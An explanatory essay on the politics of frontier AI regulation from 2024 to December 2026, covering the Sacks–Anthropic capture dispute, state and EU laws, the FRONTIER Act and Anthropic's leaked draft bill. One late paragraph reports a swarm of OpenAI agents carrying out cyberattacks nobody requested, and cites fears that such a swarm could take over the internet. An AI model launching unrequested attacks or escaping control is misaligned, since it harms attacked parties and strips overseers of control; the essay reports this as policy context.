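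On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

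Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. He compared transparency about AI models to the labels on food and medicine. He also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's transparency law, and said that acting early could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power.

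Sacks's claim about state laws is weak. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly behind them. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's total. But OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025, and Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups promoting AI. The fear-mongering claim is harder to test. 404 Media noted that many of the industry's critics would agree that talk of danger makes AI companies look more powerful and helps them shape the rules.

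However, Anthropic's warnings hurt it politically. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) judged that the company's regulatory efforts would not help it gain influence in Trump's Washington. If Anthropic had only wanted favourable federal rules, it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Both sides in the dispute had money at stake. Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm, Craft Ventures, had that July funded a start-up that made AI tools for federal contractors. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in the company.

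### Amodei's answer in August 2026

By 2026 Anthropic looked much more like the dominant company in Stigler's theory. A funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. In June Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to a drug company designing the approval process for generic versions of its own drugs. The worry extended beyond the right. Noah wanted regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026).

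The August exchange began on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. A spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks repeated the capture charge.

Amodei replied on X on 15 August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, citing the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 and a federal testing process with stricter tests for the most advanced models. He argued that AI concentrates power mainly because better models need more computing power, and that releasing weights only shifts control towards whoever has the most chips. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power more widely, as courts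 protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

He overstated the exemptions for smaller companies. He wrote that both bills fully exempted companies below a certain size, which he put at $500 million for SB 53. But SB 53 places lighter duties on smaller companies that train frontier models, such as reporting serious safety incidents. He also wrote that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold, although Anthropic's July 2024 letter proposed duties starting at the same $100 million training cost as the bill.

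Exemptions answer the claim that such laws crush small start-ups, but they do less for companies that have just grown past the threshold. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.03 per cent at Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. Stricter tests for the most capable models are better evidence for Amodei, because they would delay Anthropic's own releases while weaker rivals caught up.

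Sacks answered with nine posts, citing Stigler and pointing out that Anthropic had hired several AI officials from the Biden administration, according to TechFeed. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices, and predicted that long waits for approval would put the United States behind China. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant takes far less capital than developing AI, where the chips alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

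Amodei also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version could draw on expertise that governments lack, but it would depend on the companies it was meant to control. The risk from that dependence would vary with who appointed the body's leaders and whether a government agency could overrule them. Exempting small companies from its rules would not remove the risk.

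## Laws and proposals after the essay, November 2024 to December 2026

### The position on 30 April 2026

The eighteen months in which Anthropic had urged governments to act ended on 30 April 2026. By then California had a transparency law in force, New York had enacted one that would take effect in January 2027, and the European Union was applying its AI Act to general-purpose models. Congress had not passed a comparable law.

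When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked a group of academic experts to study frontier models. Scott Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report they published in June 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. He accepted a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the same measure of size he had criticised in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

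The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's binding rules. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

It is less clear whether Illinois's SB 315 became law by the deadline. Amodei, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated its passage to "early 2026", which could mean the legislature's vote rather than the governor's signature, so it is safer not to count it. By October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was listing it alongside the Californian and New York laws. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic names all three among the laws it has advocated and compares the transparency they require to its own disclosures.

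Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had helped pass all three state laws. His claim is about the company's lobbying, and there is no evidence that the 2024 essay brought about any of the laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries where necessary; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
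| Who verifies | No routine outside check; companies disclose any use of outside evaluators | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who is exempt | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, from the main duties | Companies below a similar revenue limit, and universities doing research | Models without "systemic risk", from the safety rules |

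All three provide some of the transparency the essay called for, though the EU's system gives more information to the regulator than to the public. SB 53 also fills a gap Anthropic had left by making it illegal for a large company to lie about its safety framework or fail to follow it.

The laws differ most on the essay's second element, the incentive to have a good policy. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The two-page policy imagined earlier would probably fail because it omits some of these, but a longer policy with weak tests would probably pass, since no Californian official can reject a policy for being weak. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, evaluate their models and request that they restrict or withdraw a model.

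That strength also makes the EU's rules more complex, so they do less well on the third element, simplicity. The code's safety chapter contains ten commitments and many detailed measures under them, whereas SB 53 is short and puts most of its burden on a few large companies. Of the three, SB 53 is the closest to what Anthropic asked for.

### Washington and the state laws

Federal policy first moved away from the essay's recommendations. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

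On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration judged too onerous. The order could not repeal state laws, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise draft that would have codified existing federal AI programmes and displaced state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The time limit partly addresses the problem that the essay had passed over, since states would recover their powers if the federal rules proved weak. But three years is a long time in AI development, and one safety group told Roll Call that the plan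 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Mythos Preview and the end of "transparency first"

On 7 April 2026, three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use to break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can repair such flaws only if they learn of them before attackers do, so Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and withheld it from the public.

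No American law required that restraint. SB 53 was already in force, but it would only have required Anthropic to publish a report on the model and its risks. A less cautious developer could have published such a report and released the model to everyone.

Amodei called Mythos Preview the most emblematic sign that the risks had arrived. In his June essay, he wrote that Anthropic had favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the worst dangers. He argued that it was now time for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

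A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, summarised the company's proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It covers four risks:

- biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- AI systems that escape their developers' control;
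- automated AI research, which could speed up the other three.

Developers would have to test for these risks, publish the results and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. They would also have to protect their model weights and training systems from theft, including by foreign states. If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could block or deter its deployment, with fines that increased with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

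This reversed much of Anthropic's 2024 opposition to enforcement before harm occurs. The company had worried that an inexperienced agency would enforce the wrong practices, and that concern still applies. To address it, Anthropic proposed outside evaluators, legal limits on the blocking power and a lighter approach at the start. There are still few qualified evaluators for the system to depend on at first, and Anthropic wanted government and industry to increase their number.

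The money thresholds leave another gap. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would fall outside the framework, however dangerous its model was. The exemption protects small competitors, but Newsom's worry about dangerous models from smaller developers applies to it.

Anthropic's position on preemption was now much clearer than in 2024. It said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that states should keep their powers over subjects such as child safety and consumer protection.

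### What happened to the prototype

In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei wrote that a rigid list of safety requirements for future models was very likely to go wrong. Requirements that hardly mattered could end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. He admitted that Anthropic had repeatedly seen this happen with its own voluntary frameworks, which include its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The 95% figure looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, but the point counts against copying an RSP into a statute, because a company can correct its own policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

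Anthropic had made such corrections several times. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold. Shortly before, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. It dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back any model whose required safeguards were not ready, reasoning that a pause by one careful company would not make the world safer if its rivals carried on. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports, which the June framework would make compulsory.

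In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped its RSP's most demanding promise partly because of competition, which weakens the essay's claim that an RSP lets a company match its safeguards to the danger and stay competitive. It also strengthens the case for a law, since a rule that binds every frontier developer removes the fear of falling behind. A law that requires only transparency would not remove that fear. Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

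### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The essay warned that governments that delayed would make hasty, badly designed rules. In June 2026 the US government acted against two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz describes the Fable 5 episode as taking a model down first and arguing about it later, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He thinks it permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

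On that account, the episode fits the warning well. Congress had not created a procedure for stopping a dangerous model, so officials improvised and did harm that a clear process might have avoided. The timing also fits, since the episode came less than two months after the deadline.

There is a good case against this reading. Anthropic had predicted bad legislation, which lasts for years and binds a whole industry, but this was an executive action against one company. Hashim portrays Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and a better safety law does not stop a government from acting capriciously. Even Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down at once, provided it follows a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge in court.

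The law Anthropic wanted in 2024 also probably would not have prevented the clash. The essay did not propose a power to block models or limits on such a power, and a transparency law would not have changed the government's national security powers. The episode supports the general point that governments improvise when they lack rules, but it is weaker evidence for the essay's particular remedy.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

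On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five co-sponsors, including Trahan. The bill came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its duties depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

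Anthropic meanwhile circulated its own bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill required outside evaluators and displaced state laws on frontier AI, but it differed in ways that angered many safety advocates.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
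| State frontier AI laws | Displaced, with exceptions such as child safety | Much the same |
| Power of states to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not specifically barred | Barred, for legislatures and courts |
| Company security, loss of containment and automated research | Weaker provisions, in Hashim's judgement | Stronger provisions |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

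If an evaluator, chosen and paid by the developer, finds such a danger, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce must then ask a federal court to stop the company, since it cannot issue the order itself, and must make its own detailed case in addition to the evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it was under existing law.

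Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. That concern is reasonable after the Fable 5 episode. Cimino compared the procedure to the emergency powers that governments use against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that AI, unlike those ordinary dangers, could cause irreversible catastrophes. He added that in an emergency the workplace safety law lets a court halt a hazard without first notifying the employer.

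Cimino also noted that the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds came from Californian law. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas the draft used them to decide when the government could step in and also required the danger to be imminent. The same thresholds are therefore far more restrictive in the draft.

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which would have been difficult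 with evidence from an incident that caused no casualties.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also criticized the rules for evaluators, predicting that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" checks at the lowest price. The draft forbade fees that depended on the result, but a developer could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Commerce could never raise the standards, so once the bill had displaced state laws, only Congress could correct a mistake. That restriction worsens a problem Amodei had complained about in June, that fixed requirements are hard to change once they are law.

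The critics' case is stronger, largely because the draft fell short of Anthropic's own June proposals. Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, and Anthropic had opposed preemption by any law weaker than its framework. Cimino said the company had held since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should displace state law, but the October 2024 essay did not include that condition.

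Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds too. He offered only to discuss blocking further. He said the draft left out some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, because Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation.

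### November and December 2026

Those newer ideas went well beyond Anthropic's 2024 position. In September, Amodei had called for companies to slow down in improving their models and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. This was an early outline, and no revised version of the leaked bill appears to have become public by early December.

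In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some safety researchers thought he was still asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States' lead over China is shorter than that, Lifland thought this would probably require an international agreement, and favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking one.

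The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

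Congress had still not enacted a federal standard by early December 2026. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
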